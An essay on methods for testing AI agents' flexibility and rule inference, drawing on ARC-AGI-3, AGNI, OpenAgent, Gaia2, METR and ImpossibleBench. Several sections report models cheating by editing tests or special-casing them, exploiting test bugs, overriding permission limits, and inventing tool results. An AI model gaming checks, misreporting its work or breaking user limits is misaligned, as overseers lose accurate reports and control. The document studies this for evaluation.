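Continual-ARC measures whether experience helped, but not what a model believed about a task. ARC-AGI-3 recordings give some evidence of that because they include the models' written reasoning as well as their moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) covers 160 runs. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three common failures.

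In the game cd82, the player recreates a target picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth move that one action turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It never combined these facts into a plan, and it scored 0%. The most common failure ARC Prize found was of this kind, where a model correctly observes what an action does but doesn't work out how the game works.

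GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as if it were Breakout, an arcade game in which the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks. It wasted moves on actions suited to Breakout and also scored 0%.

An easy level of a game can be solved with a wrong rule about how the game works. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the wrong rule that a click teleported its character. The next level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but Opus kept relying on the same rule and never recovered.

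In ka59, the next level acts as a follow-up item, exposing the mistaken theory that was not visible in the first level's score. However, a model can fail a later level even when its earlier success was not lucky. According to the same analysis, Opus correctly understood the mirrored movement in the first level of ar25 but went wrong after the next level added a movable mirror axis.

This kind of evidence is useful for finding explanations but weak for measuring how common they are. ARC Prize did not publish a count for each failure. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from separate runs that prompted it to describe its thinking, because the standard runs did not return it. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal what determined its moves. The readings can also conflict. A month later, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stated that Opus 4.7 had taken 136 actions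 to complete the first level of ar25 by trial and error and had never put the rule into words. The two accounts may describe different runs, but they contradict each other on whether the model understood the level.

The harness's poor memory is another possible explanation. After reading the analysis, OpenAI found similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed much of it to the model losing its earlier reasoning.

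Later models scored far higher, up to 100% by November, but ARC Prize does not appear to have repeated the full analysis on them. Its short notes on Opus 4.8 describe a similar problem further into a game. In dc22, the model completed three levels and then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, switching between five contradictory theories. For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize described the compact notation the model used to record objects, rules and plans, but did not sort the model's failures into the same three types. Since later levels build on earlier ones, a model that completes a whole game efficiently has probably carried its rules forward within that game. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, and its failures in that run would be a good place to look for the older mistakes.

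### A procedure for the tester

These studies suggest a way to add follow-up items to an existing test. The numbers below are a starting point, since the best evidence on how many items to use comes from one model and 20 tasks.

1. **List the rival rules.** For each task, write down the intended rule and any other rule that gives the right answer to the original item. Wrong answers from people are a good source, because the PotARCin models generally found human mistakes the hardest to recognise as wrong. Check that the examples rule out each rival, and add an example if they don't.

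2. **Write five follow-ups before testing any system.** Use two new inputs on which the intended rule and its rivals give different answers. Then ask for an input that would produce a given output, a repair of a plausible wrong answer, and a program that carries out the rule. The program can be run on hundreds of inputs, but a system that can't write code needs another new input instead. Avoid relying on yes-or-no questions. In PotARCin's classification test, a system that always answered "no" would have passed 19.1% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

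3. **Start each follow-up from the same point.** Save the conversation after the original answer and give each follow-up to a fresh copy, without saying whether the answer was right. The system then has access to its earlier work, and one follow-up cannot help with another. Using a new conversation with only the examples tests whether the system can infer the rule again, so those results need a separate label.

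4. **Use two rounds, or five for an important decision.** A round means a new version of all five items. GPT-5.4 failed at least one of ten PotARCin rounds on 15 of 20 tasks that it had previously passed. Two rounds were enough to expose 11 of those 15 tasks, and five exposed 13.

5. **Add a control for ordinary mistakes.** Give the system the same number of new inputs in the original format, chosen so that the rival rules agree. If it fails these as often as the follow-ups, the problem is probably general unreliability. Give both sets to people as well, to find out whether the follow-ups are reasonable.

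6. **Report two results.** "Solved" is the share of all tasks on which the original answer was right. "Carried over" is the share of solved tasks on which the system also passed every follow-up. For example, a report might say: "Solved 80 of 100. Carried over on 52 of those 80 (65%). Passed every control item on 68 of those 80 (85%)." With 80 solved tasks, the margin of error on the 65% is about 10 points either way; with 20, it would be about 21. Give the results for each type of follow-up too, including on unsolved tasks, because a system may infer the rule and make a slip in the original answer. To compare two systems, use the tasks that both solved, or a system that solved only the easiest ones may seem to carry its rules over better.

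If a system keeps a memory, the tester can also repeat each task later with a new input and add tasks the system has not seen. She should compare the results with those of the same system with its memory wiped, and report separately how much effort the memory saves on repeated tasks and on unseen ones.

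## Measuring flexibility by changing the conditions of a task

Follow-up items show which rule a system has inferred. To test flexibility, the tester instead states the goal plainly and blocks the system's usual way of reaching it.

### The paired design

Suppose an agent, a model that works on a computer by typing commands, has to write a report and save it in the folder /workspace. It usually succeeds, but always relies on being able to write to that folder. The tester then makes a copy of the task in which the folder is read-only. The instruction and the grading program stay the same, but the agent's usual command fails. If the agent works out why and still delivers the report, it has found another way to reach the same goal.

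Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, use a folder like this to explain environmental novelty. They treat a task as an instruction, an environment and a grader, and change only the environment:

original task = (instruction, environment, grader)

changed task = (instruction, changed environment, grader)

The tester first needs a successful run on the original task. The change then has to make the agent's original solution fail. For example, making a folder read-only doesn't affect an agent that saves its files elsewhere. The changed task also has to have another solution, since an agent can't show flexibility on an impossible task.

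The agent gets no warning of the change. Singh and colleagues accept any recovery that completes the original task, which could include making the folder writable again, whether or not the agent was permitted to do that.

Researchers were deliberately changing test environments before language models could act as agents. In 2019 DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Its test environments included Monopoly and a game resembling Minecraft. Some teams invented changes to these games, and others built agents that had to cope without knowing what would change. Singh and colleagues note that research on unexpected changes mostly used games, simulations and robots, and that the agents often had separate components for detecting a change, diagnosing it and updating their behaviour.

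The designer of a board game can list its rules and change one of them. But a language model with a command line can combine tools in so many ways that a tester can't tell from the instruction which conditions the model will depend on, and has to watch it work to find out.

### How AGNI builds a changed task

AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), which Singh and colleagues published in September 2026, automates this process. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does every job in it that needs a language model. In one of their tasks, the agent has to start a server in the background, train a small statistical model and register it with the server. AGNI produces a changed version of such a task as follows:

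1. **Sample successful runs.** GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times, with at most 32 turns per attempt. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. **Extract the assumptions.** GPT-5.5 compares the successful and failed runs with a reference solution and lists what they relied on that the instruction did not guarantee. In the server task, the runs relied on nohup, a command that keeps a program running after the user logs out.
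3. **Propose ways to break one.** The candidates can change what the agent observes, which tools it can use, what it is permitted to do or how the environment responds. AGNI generates five for each category that applies and removes duplicates and unpromising ideas.
4. **Build the change.** GPT-5.5 edits the environment and writes a new reference solution. Here it added a fake nohup that refuses to launch the server. Starting the server without nohup still works.
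5. **Run both solutions.** The old reference solution must fail in the changed environment, and the new one must pass the original grader.
6. **Try the changed task afresh.** GPT-5.5 makes eight new attempts without being told of the change, and at least one must succeed.
7. **Inspect the attempts.** AGNI rejects the task if any successful run did not adapt to the change. It also rejects it if any run shows reward hacking, such as faking a file that the grader checks, even if the trick failed.

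The final test has 345 pairs: 140 from Endless Terminals (a large collection of command-line tasks), 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2). Singh and colleagues also made 4,000 changed tasks for training.

Some changes, such as the fake nohup, produce an obvious error message. With others, every command appears to work, so the agent can notice the change only by doubting a result that looks finished. In one task, the agent counts the log-file lines that contain ERROR, WARNING or INFO. The changed version stores the same text in a different encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing and reports a count of zero. In another task, a table of three software releases repeats its header row before the last release, and a script that skips only the first line treats the repeated header as a fourth release.

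### Adaptation gap, disclosure gain and recovery fraction

Each model attempts the original tasks, the changed tasks, and a third version whose instruction states exactly what has changed but gives no advice on what to do about it. Singh and colleagues calculate three measures from the success rates:

adaptation gap = success rate on original tasks − success rate on changed tasks

disclosure gain = success rate with the change disclosed − success rate on changed tasks

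recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

Suppose a model solves 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed ones and 81% of the changed ones after disclosure. Its adaptation gap is 30 points and its disclosure gain is 21 points, so the recovery fraction is 70%. The other 9 points are lost even after disclosure. Part of that loss may be unrelated to flexibility, because the new solution may take more work.

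The recovery fraction is unreliable when the gap is small. If a model loses two points and disclosure adds three, the fraction is 150%, but random variation between runs could easily produce both differences.

### Results for seven models

Each model attempted every task five times with the same harness. The table gives the success rates on the original and changed tasks, then the second rate as a share of the first.

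| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% (77%) | 93.2% → 71.7% (77%) | 88.8% → 79.7% (90%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% (66%) | 65.0% → 39.5% (61%) | 75.9% → 46.6% (61%) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% (81%) | 83.6% → 58.3% (70%) | 73.8% → 61.4% (83%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% (83%) | 70.2% → 49.3% (70%) | 66.0% → 54.0% (82%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% (37%) | 52.7% → 17.6% (33%) | 28.0% → 13.3% (48%) |
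| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% (49%) | 48.3% → 16.6% (34%) | 40.0% → 16.6% (42%) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% (37%) | 32.4% → 10.3% (32%) | 21.1% → 6.9% (33%) |
| Average adaptation gap | 30.7 points | 26.0 points | 16.5 points |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three sets. The size of the gap is hard to interpret without the original success rate, because a model that rarely succeeded on the original tasks has few points to lose, however badly it adapts. On TB-Lite, GPT-5.5 fell from 93.2% to 71.7% and Mistral-Large-3 from 32.4% to 10.3%. Their gaps are nearly equal, at 21.5 and 22.1 points, but GPT-5.5 kept 77% of its original success rate and Mistral only 32%. Of the seven models on TB-Lite, Mistral ranks third by gap and last by the share it kept.

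The same problem affects comparisons between task sets. The average gap is smaller on TB-Lite than on Endless Terminals, but the models lost a larger share of their average success rate on TB-Lite (41%, compared with 37% on Endless Terminals).

The share can also change a lot because of a handful of runs if a model solves few of the original tasks. A report should therefore give both success rates, so that readers can work out the gap and the share themselves.

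Singh and colleagues conclude that strong performance on the original tasks does not reliably predict adaptation. Their best example is GPT-5.4-mini, which beat Kimi-2.6 by 1.8 points on the original Endless Terminals tasks but trailed it by 12.8 points on the changed ones. But the same four models led on both versions of all three task sets, and on TB-Lite all seven models ranked in the same order before and after the changes. Original scores seem to be a good rough guide to which models adapt better, though models with similar scores can adapt very differently.

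The models also used different amounts of reasoning, from high effort for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini to none for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok-4.20. On Endless Terminals, raising GPT-5.4-mini's effort from low to high increased its success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and reduced its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2% to 35.3% with more effort, but its gap shrank by only four points because it also did better on the original tasks. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high effort. A ranking of models by flexibility could therefore change with the reasoning settings. The tests included none of the models that led ARC-AGI-3 later in the year.

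### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

On Endless Terminals, telling the models what had changed recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. The models could therefore recover most of the lost successes once they knew about the change. But they were told both that something had changed and what it was, so the result can't show whether a model had failed to notice the problem or failed to understand it. Telling the models only that "something in this environment has changed" would help to separate the two.

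Singh and colleagues instead had GPT-5.5 label the steps of each run. A run reached recognition if the agent treated the evidence as unexpected, diagnosis if it identified the cause well enough to respond, and revision if it got past the obstacle with a new method.

| Share of runs on changed Endless Terminals tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was wrong | 80.6% | 80.0% |
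| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the method successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Passed the grader | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models noticed that something was wrong equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much less likely to find the cause. It also repeated a failed approach, or a trivial variant of it, in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Singh and colleagues emphasise this difference between models that adapt more and less successfully.

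GPT-5.5's failures follow a different pattern. It rarely got stuck after recognising a problem, but in 19.4% of its runs it never recognised one. Its total failure rate was 25.5%, so most of its failures probably came from not noticing anything wrong. Two of the published examples roughly fit this explanation. In the log-file task, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious but ran more searches of the same kind and then reported that the words were absent. GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model, looked at the raw bytes, recognised the encoding and got the right counts of 4, 3 and 8. In the other task, the agent had to build a login service, and a hidden setting made the finished program crash on startup. One GPT-5.5 run launched the program, read the error and fixed it. Another stopped after confirming that the program file existed.

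Diagnosis seems to matter even when an agent gets past the obstacle. GPT-OSS-120B completed 64% of tasks when it diagnosed the cause before changing its method, compared with 22% when it changed its method without a diagnosis. All seven models completed more tasks when they diagnosed the cause first. This pattern doesn't prove that diagnosis caused the successes, because changes to a task that are hard to diagnose may also leave more work to do afterwards.

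Persistence is ambiguous in the same way. GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on changed tasks than on the originals, while the models that adapted worst used less than one extra turn. Those models may have failed because they gave up early, but the gap could also arise because a model that finds a new method needs extra turns to carry it out. Mistral-Large-3 did often stop too soon, declaring itself finished immediately after a failed or partial step in 31% of its runs.

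### What training improved

Singh and colleagues then trained several versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained most of them with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, and one with ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will display. The results below are for Endless Terminals tasks that were not in the training data.

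| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO on original tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO on original tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO on original tasks and changed versions of different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO on original tasks and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
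| As above, with the model naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary training made adaptation worse if judged only by the gap. For GRPO, the gap grew because the model became more skilled but no better at keeping its successes. But ECHO nearly doubled the share of successes the model kept while the gap grew by 13 points, so the gap is as misleading here as it was for Mistral.

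With the same amount of data, training on changed tasks more than doubled success on new changed tasks and lowered success on the original tasks little or not at all. In the last version, the model also had to label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. This raised success on changed tasks by another eight points, although the model was still rewarded only for completing the task.

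Rewarding the labelled behaviour directly achieved much less. The best of three schemes raised success from 37.9% to 38.8%. Another scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after it had stopped to diagnose a failure. The model learned to produce the rewarded steps without getting better at the tasks. It diagnosed the problem or revised its approach soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but 41.2% of its commands failed, up from 17.0%, and its success on changed tasks dropped to 25.1%.

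It is less clear how far the gains from training on changed tasks would carry over to other kinds of change. AGNI generated the changes for both training and testing, so the trained model had already met the kinds of obstacle that AGNI tends to produce, which made the test less novel by the developer-aware standard. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, training on changed versions of the same tasks raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%. The larger Qwen3-14B improved from 24.6% to 35.5% on Endless Terminals and from 2.9% to 5.5% on TB-Lite. This is some evidence of transfer, but the TB-Lite scores are very low, and AGNI generated those changes too.

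### How GPT-5.5 shaped the test

GPT-5.5 was evaluated on a test that it had built and filtered. The filter probably favoured it, because it kept only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once in eight attempts, and no other model's results were used in this way. A changed task that Kimi-2.6 could solve but GPT-5.5 failed all eight times, for example, would have been left out.

AGNI's choice of changes works in the opposite direction, because it breaks assumptions found in GPT-5.5's runs, which a model with different habits might never depend on. Singh and colleagues checked for this and found that the models used the changed component in 90.7% to 99.0% of their runs on changed tasks. No model avoided it in more than 2.7% of its successes. The changes were therefore relevant to all seven models. But any run that touches the affected tool or file counts as using the component, so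 the check doesn't show that every model relied on the same assumption about it.

The scores don't show which effect is stronger. GPT-5.5 kept the largest share of its successes on TB-Lite and TB-2, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-2.6 both kept a larger share on Endless Terminals, so any advantage GPT-5.5 had was not enough to put it first on all three. The size of any such advantage is unknown.

AGNI's filters also affect the size of the gaps. Discarding changes that leave the old solution working makes the gaps larger, and discarding changes that always make GPT-5.5 fail makes them smaller. Singh and colleagues then sampled the pairs to cover a range of difficulty. The average gap of 26 points on TB-Lite therefore doesn't estimate how often an ordinary software update would make an agent fail.

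GPT-5.5 was also the judge, and it rated 72% of the changes at 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice. When it labelled the steps of a run, it could see whether the run had passed. It was told not to infer a diagnosis from a pass, but knowing that a run passed may still lead a judge to read an ambiguous step more generously. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't fully remove such biases. A stronger design would have several models build the pairs and score each model only on pairs built by others, with people checking a sample of the labels.

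### Changing requests, tools and feedback

OpenAgent, which Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers a wider range of changes in a much smaller world. It has 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, such as one that finds a place's name from its phone number. Instead of deriving changes from an agent's runs, Lv, Wu and colleagues chose them in advance:

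- **Requests:** vague wording, or a simple question buried in irrelevant detail.
- **Tools:** new names, altered rules, or tools that the agent must use in a different order.
- **Feedback:** an error message, an empty reply, or a notice that another tool has replaced the one the agent called.
- **Domain:** the same chains of steps in medical registration instead of map searches.

Not all of these changes are environmental novelty. For example, rewording a request changes the instruction. Changing a ticket discount from 50% to 10% changes the correct answer, so it tests whether the agent reads the current rule. The change that most closely matches AGNI is one where a tool stops working but an alternative remains.

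Lv and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters. One learned by imitating worked examples and the other by reinforcement learning. Because they controlled the training, they could keep the changes used in the test out of it, which nobody can do for a commercial model. The table gives the accuracy of both final versions, with a range where they ran the test on three tools separately.

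| Condition | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82% | 91% |
| The tool names its replacement | 49–65% | 89–90% |
| The tool returns an error | 46–61% | 54–76% |
| The tool returns nothing | 46–62% | 50–69% |
| The order of the tools is reversed | 40% | 44% |
| Medical registration | 59% | 88% |

When the feedback named a replacement, the version trained by reinforcement learning lost almost no accuracy. The version trained by imitation often continued as if its call had worked and made up the result. When the feedback was only an error or an empty reply, both versions lost a lot of accuracy. Reinforcement learning apparently improved the model's ability to follow a correction much more than its ability to find one.

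To measure how quickly an agent abandons a failed call, Lv and colleagues use

exploration score = e^−(n − 1)

where n is the number of invalid attempts. An agent that switches after one failure scores 1, one that fails twice scores 0.37, and one that fails three times scores 0.14. The formula alone can't explain all the published averages. Some are exactly zero for a model that made only about three calls per task, so an agent that never switched presumably scored zero.

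The scores separate skill from flexibility. When a tool returned an error, the untrained model scored between 0.33 and 0.80, and the final reinforcement-learning version scored between 0.15 and 0.52. The untrained model was quicker to try something else for two of the three tools, even though it answered only 21% to 25% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% to 76% for the trained model. Training with tools that always worked seems to have made the model better at the task but less ready to abandon a failing tool.

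OpenAgent also includes tasks that have become impossible, which AGNI excludes. The agent should stop and say so, and the refusal rate is the share of these tasks on which it does. When a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed, the imitating version refused 0.2% of the time, against 12.2% for the untrained model. The version trained by reinforcement learning also rarely refused, but for a different reason. It often said that the tool was unavailable and then invented an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest that its training rewarded answers but never rewarded admitting that there was none.

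They fixed most of this in the imitating version by altering 30% of its training examples. Its refusal rate rose to 99.6%. An agent that refuses everything would also have a high refusal rate, but this one still solved most tasks in which a tool's feedback named a replacement. Its accuracy on those tasks was 5.3 points lower than on unchanged tasks, compared with 45.3 points lower before. The two improvements came from different examples. Training only on unexpected feedback left the refusal rate at 1.7%, while training only on fatal errors raised it to 99.2% but did little to help the agent use a replacement. Testers should therefore measure recovery and refusal separately.

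The altered examples included redirected tools and fatal errors, the same changes used in these tests. The high scores therefore show that the model can learn these responses, but not that it would cope with a kind of failure it had never practised. The study also used only one small model and 12 tools, so it is weak evidence about imitation and reinforcement learning in general.

### Changes during a task

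AGNI makes its change before the agent starts, but in Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta Superintelligence Labs described in *ARE* (2025), the situation changes while the agent is working. Gaia2 simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, messages and a calendar. Time passes while the agent thinks, and other people may reply or cancel plans.

In its 160 adaptability scenarios, the changes result from the agent's own earlier actions. For example, a user asks the agent to arrange a property viewing with a friend, and the friend then suggests a different property or time. The agent has to notice the reply, replace the listing and reschedule the viewing. This tests whether the agent keeps track of events and updates its plan, which AGNI's fixed changes do not test. It is a weaker test of diagnosis because, as in AGNI's disclosed version, the agent is told in advance how to respond. Here,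 the user has already explained what to do if the friend proposes something else.

The grading also limits what Gaia2 can show about flexibility. It compares every action that changes something on the phone with a list of correct actions prepared by a person. This method agreed with human judgements on 98% of 450 runs, but it allows only one correct set of such actions for each scenario. An agent that sends a message through a different app from the one listed fails, even if the message arrives. AGNI's graders check the outcome instead, so they can give credit for an approach that nobody planned.

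Gaia2's noise scenarios come closer to the paired design. They repeat existing scenarios with altered tool interfaces, random tool failures and irrelevant messages, while the correct actions stay the same. A tester could calculate an adaptation gap from the two versions. However, a random failure may affect a tool the agent doesn't need, or disappear when the agent tries again. A small gap could mean either that the agent adapted well or that the noise never stopped it from using its usual method.

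## Separating permitted workarounds from broken limits

An agent that gets past an obstacle may have found a good alternative, or it may have done something its user had ruled out. Suppose the agent in the read-only folder task is told not to change the folder's permissions, but may use an upload tool that can still place files there. One agent finds the tool and uploads its report. Another makes the folder writable, saves the report and restores the old permissions. Both reports end up in the right place, so a grader that checks only the final state gives the two agents the same mark.

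This can make a system look more flexible than it is. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 90% on the original tasks to 60% on the changed ones. If a quarter of its successes on the changed tasks came from overriding a limit, it properly solved only 45% of the changed tasks, and its adaptation gap is 45 points instead of 30. AGNI discards a changed task if its trial runs show reward hacking, but another model may still break a limit on the tasks that remain.

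### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had to decide how to score such runs when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. This is how long a task takes a human expert when the model succeeds at tasks of that length about half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model may finish them much faster.

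According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times most tasks by paying skilled professionals to do them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which can take this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and b sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives ½ when t = h.

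In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the result depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
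|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A moderate change in the success rate on long tasks can change the horizon a lot. In a hypothetical example, a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (4 of 7) if the tester excludes the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A curve with b = 0.5 through each rate gives horizons of about 7, 28 and 87 hours.

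METR also lacked tasks long enough to measure these horizons. The suite it described in March had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The figures of 71 and 270 hours therefore come from extending the curve past the longest task. Dropping the runs with cheating made this problem worse, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

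METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Even the lowest has a wide interval and depends on METR having caught the cheating. The choice of scoring rule also changes the result far more here than the choice of curve. METR estimated in March that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, whereas the highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than 20 times the lowest.

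Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model finishes a task properly, which is what most users want to know. But it can understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have managed without it. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model can pass by any means. Dropping the runs where the model cheated would be fair only if it cheated at random, which it probably doesn't.

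METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should reduce the need to extrapolate the curve, but METR will still have to decide how to count cheating.

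### A record with four outcomes

A tester can leave that choice to the reader by recording how each run ended:

- **Completed within limits:** the agent reached the goal and broke no limit.
- **Stopped and reported:** the agent broke no limit, stopped, and gave an accurate account of what was in the way.
- **Completed by breaking a limit:** the agent reached the goal, but only by doing something it was not permitted to do.
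- **Failed:** the agent did not reach the goal and did not report the problem accurately. This includes claiming a success that did not happen.

The table shows invented results for two systems on the same 100 tasks.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed within limits | 66 | 48 |
| Stopped and reported | 22 | 3 |
| Completed by breaking a limit | 4 | 22 |
| Failed | 8 | 27 |
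| Completion rate from the final state alone | 70% | 70% |

A grader that checks only the final state would give these systems the same score. Yet nearly a third of System B's completed tasks involved a broken limit, compared with about one in 18 of System A's. Readers can also apply any of METR's rules to the table. The success rates for Systems A and B are 66% and 48% if runs with broken limits count as failures, 69% and 62% if those runs are left out, and 70% for both if they count as successes.

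The systems also differ when they don't complete the task. System A accurately described the problem to its user in 22 of its 30 uncompleted runs, while System B did so in only three. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) criticises existing tests for grouping honest failures and deliberate stops together, although stopping is a separate behaviour that testers can influence.

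The record is more useful if it also counts failed runs in which the agent broke a limit, because an unsuccessful attempt can still do damage. If System B did this in nine of its 27 failures, it broke limits in 31 runs, nine more than the table shows. It also helps to record which tasks had a permitted solution. Stopping is the right response when there is none, but otherwise it may mean that the agent gave up too soon.

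To fill in the record, the tester needs a log of what the agent did. Software can check the log for specific actions, such as a change to a folder's permissions, but other cases require judgement. METR uses software and staff to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. Relying on a language model alone is risky. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found that two Claude models detected 86–89% of known cheating on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger software projects.

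### Tasks with no honest solution

It is much easier to identify a broken limit if the agent cannot succeed without breaking one. Zhong and colleagues built their benchmark on this idea. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests that check the code, so that the tests contradicted the written description:

- In the one-off version, a single test expects the wrong answer. If a function should return 4, for example, the test requires 5.
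- In the conflicting version, the original test stays and a second one contradicts it, so the same function has to return both 4 and 5.

The instructions give the task description priority over the tests and forbid changing the tests. A model that follows them will therefore fail, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the contradictory tests. For the larger projects, the researchers removed a task if the original correct solution or the unchanged code passed these tests. The final set has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software projects, and 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench, another benchmark, each in both versions.

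The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off project tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. On the conflicting project tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected result.

These models are more than a year old, and their exact rates are also uncertain. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that the benchmark's changes had broken test files in 54 of 348 one-off project tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones. Some files no longer compiled. If GPT-5 passed none of those 66 tasks, its 54% cheating rate would rise to about 67% on the remaining tasks. But a model might also have repaired a broken file and passed, which the benchmark would have counted as cheating, so the true rate could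 also be lower than reported.

Later studies use impossible tasks to examine what leads an agent to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Every agent received an explicit list of forbidden shortcuts. An honest agent could either write ABORT and explain why the task was impossible, or submit correct code that failed the faulty test. *The Troy Moment* (2026) also uses tasks with no legitimate solution to study when an agent stops, asks for help, reinterprets the limit or carries on.

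Other recent tests cover a wider range of shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety on which cheating rates range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that rates on a 25-scenario tracker by the security company Gray Swan range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5.5's rate on the tracker is 4.1%, less than half its CheatBench rate. A model's cheating rate on one set of tasks is a poor estimate of how often it will cheat on others.

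### How far unclear instructions explain the results

A model that breaks a rule may have misunderstood it. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the short problems in which a test conflicted with the description. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests without modifying them. No correct program could pass them all, so a model that wrote a special case for the faulty test was arguably following instructions. The strictest prompt told the model to stop if it found a faulty test, explain the fault and not tailor its code to the tests.

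| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose prompt replaced by the strictest | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% → 1% |
| Loose prompt replaced by the strictest | Short problems | o3 | Over 85% → 33% |
| Looser prompt replaced by a strict one | Software projects | GPT-5 | 66% → 54% |
| Looser prompt replaced by a strict one | Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% → 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | Software projects | GPT-5 | 54% → 9% |
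| Option to stop and call for a human | Software projects | o3 | 49% → 12% |

On the short problems, unclear instructions seem to explain nearly all of GPT-5's cheating and much of o3's. They explain less of the cheating on the software projects, although a contradiction may be harder to notice there, so a model may not have realised that the instruction to stop applied. Failing to notice the contradiction wouldn't excuse editing the tests, which the instructions plainly forbade. Such edits made up more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting project tasks.

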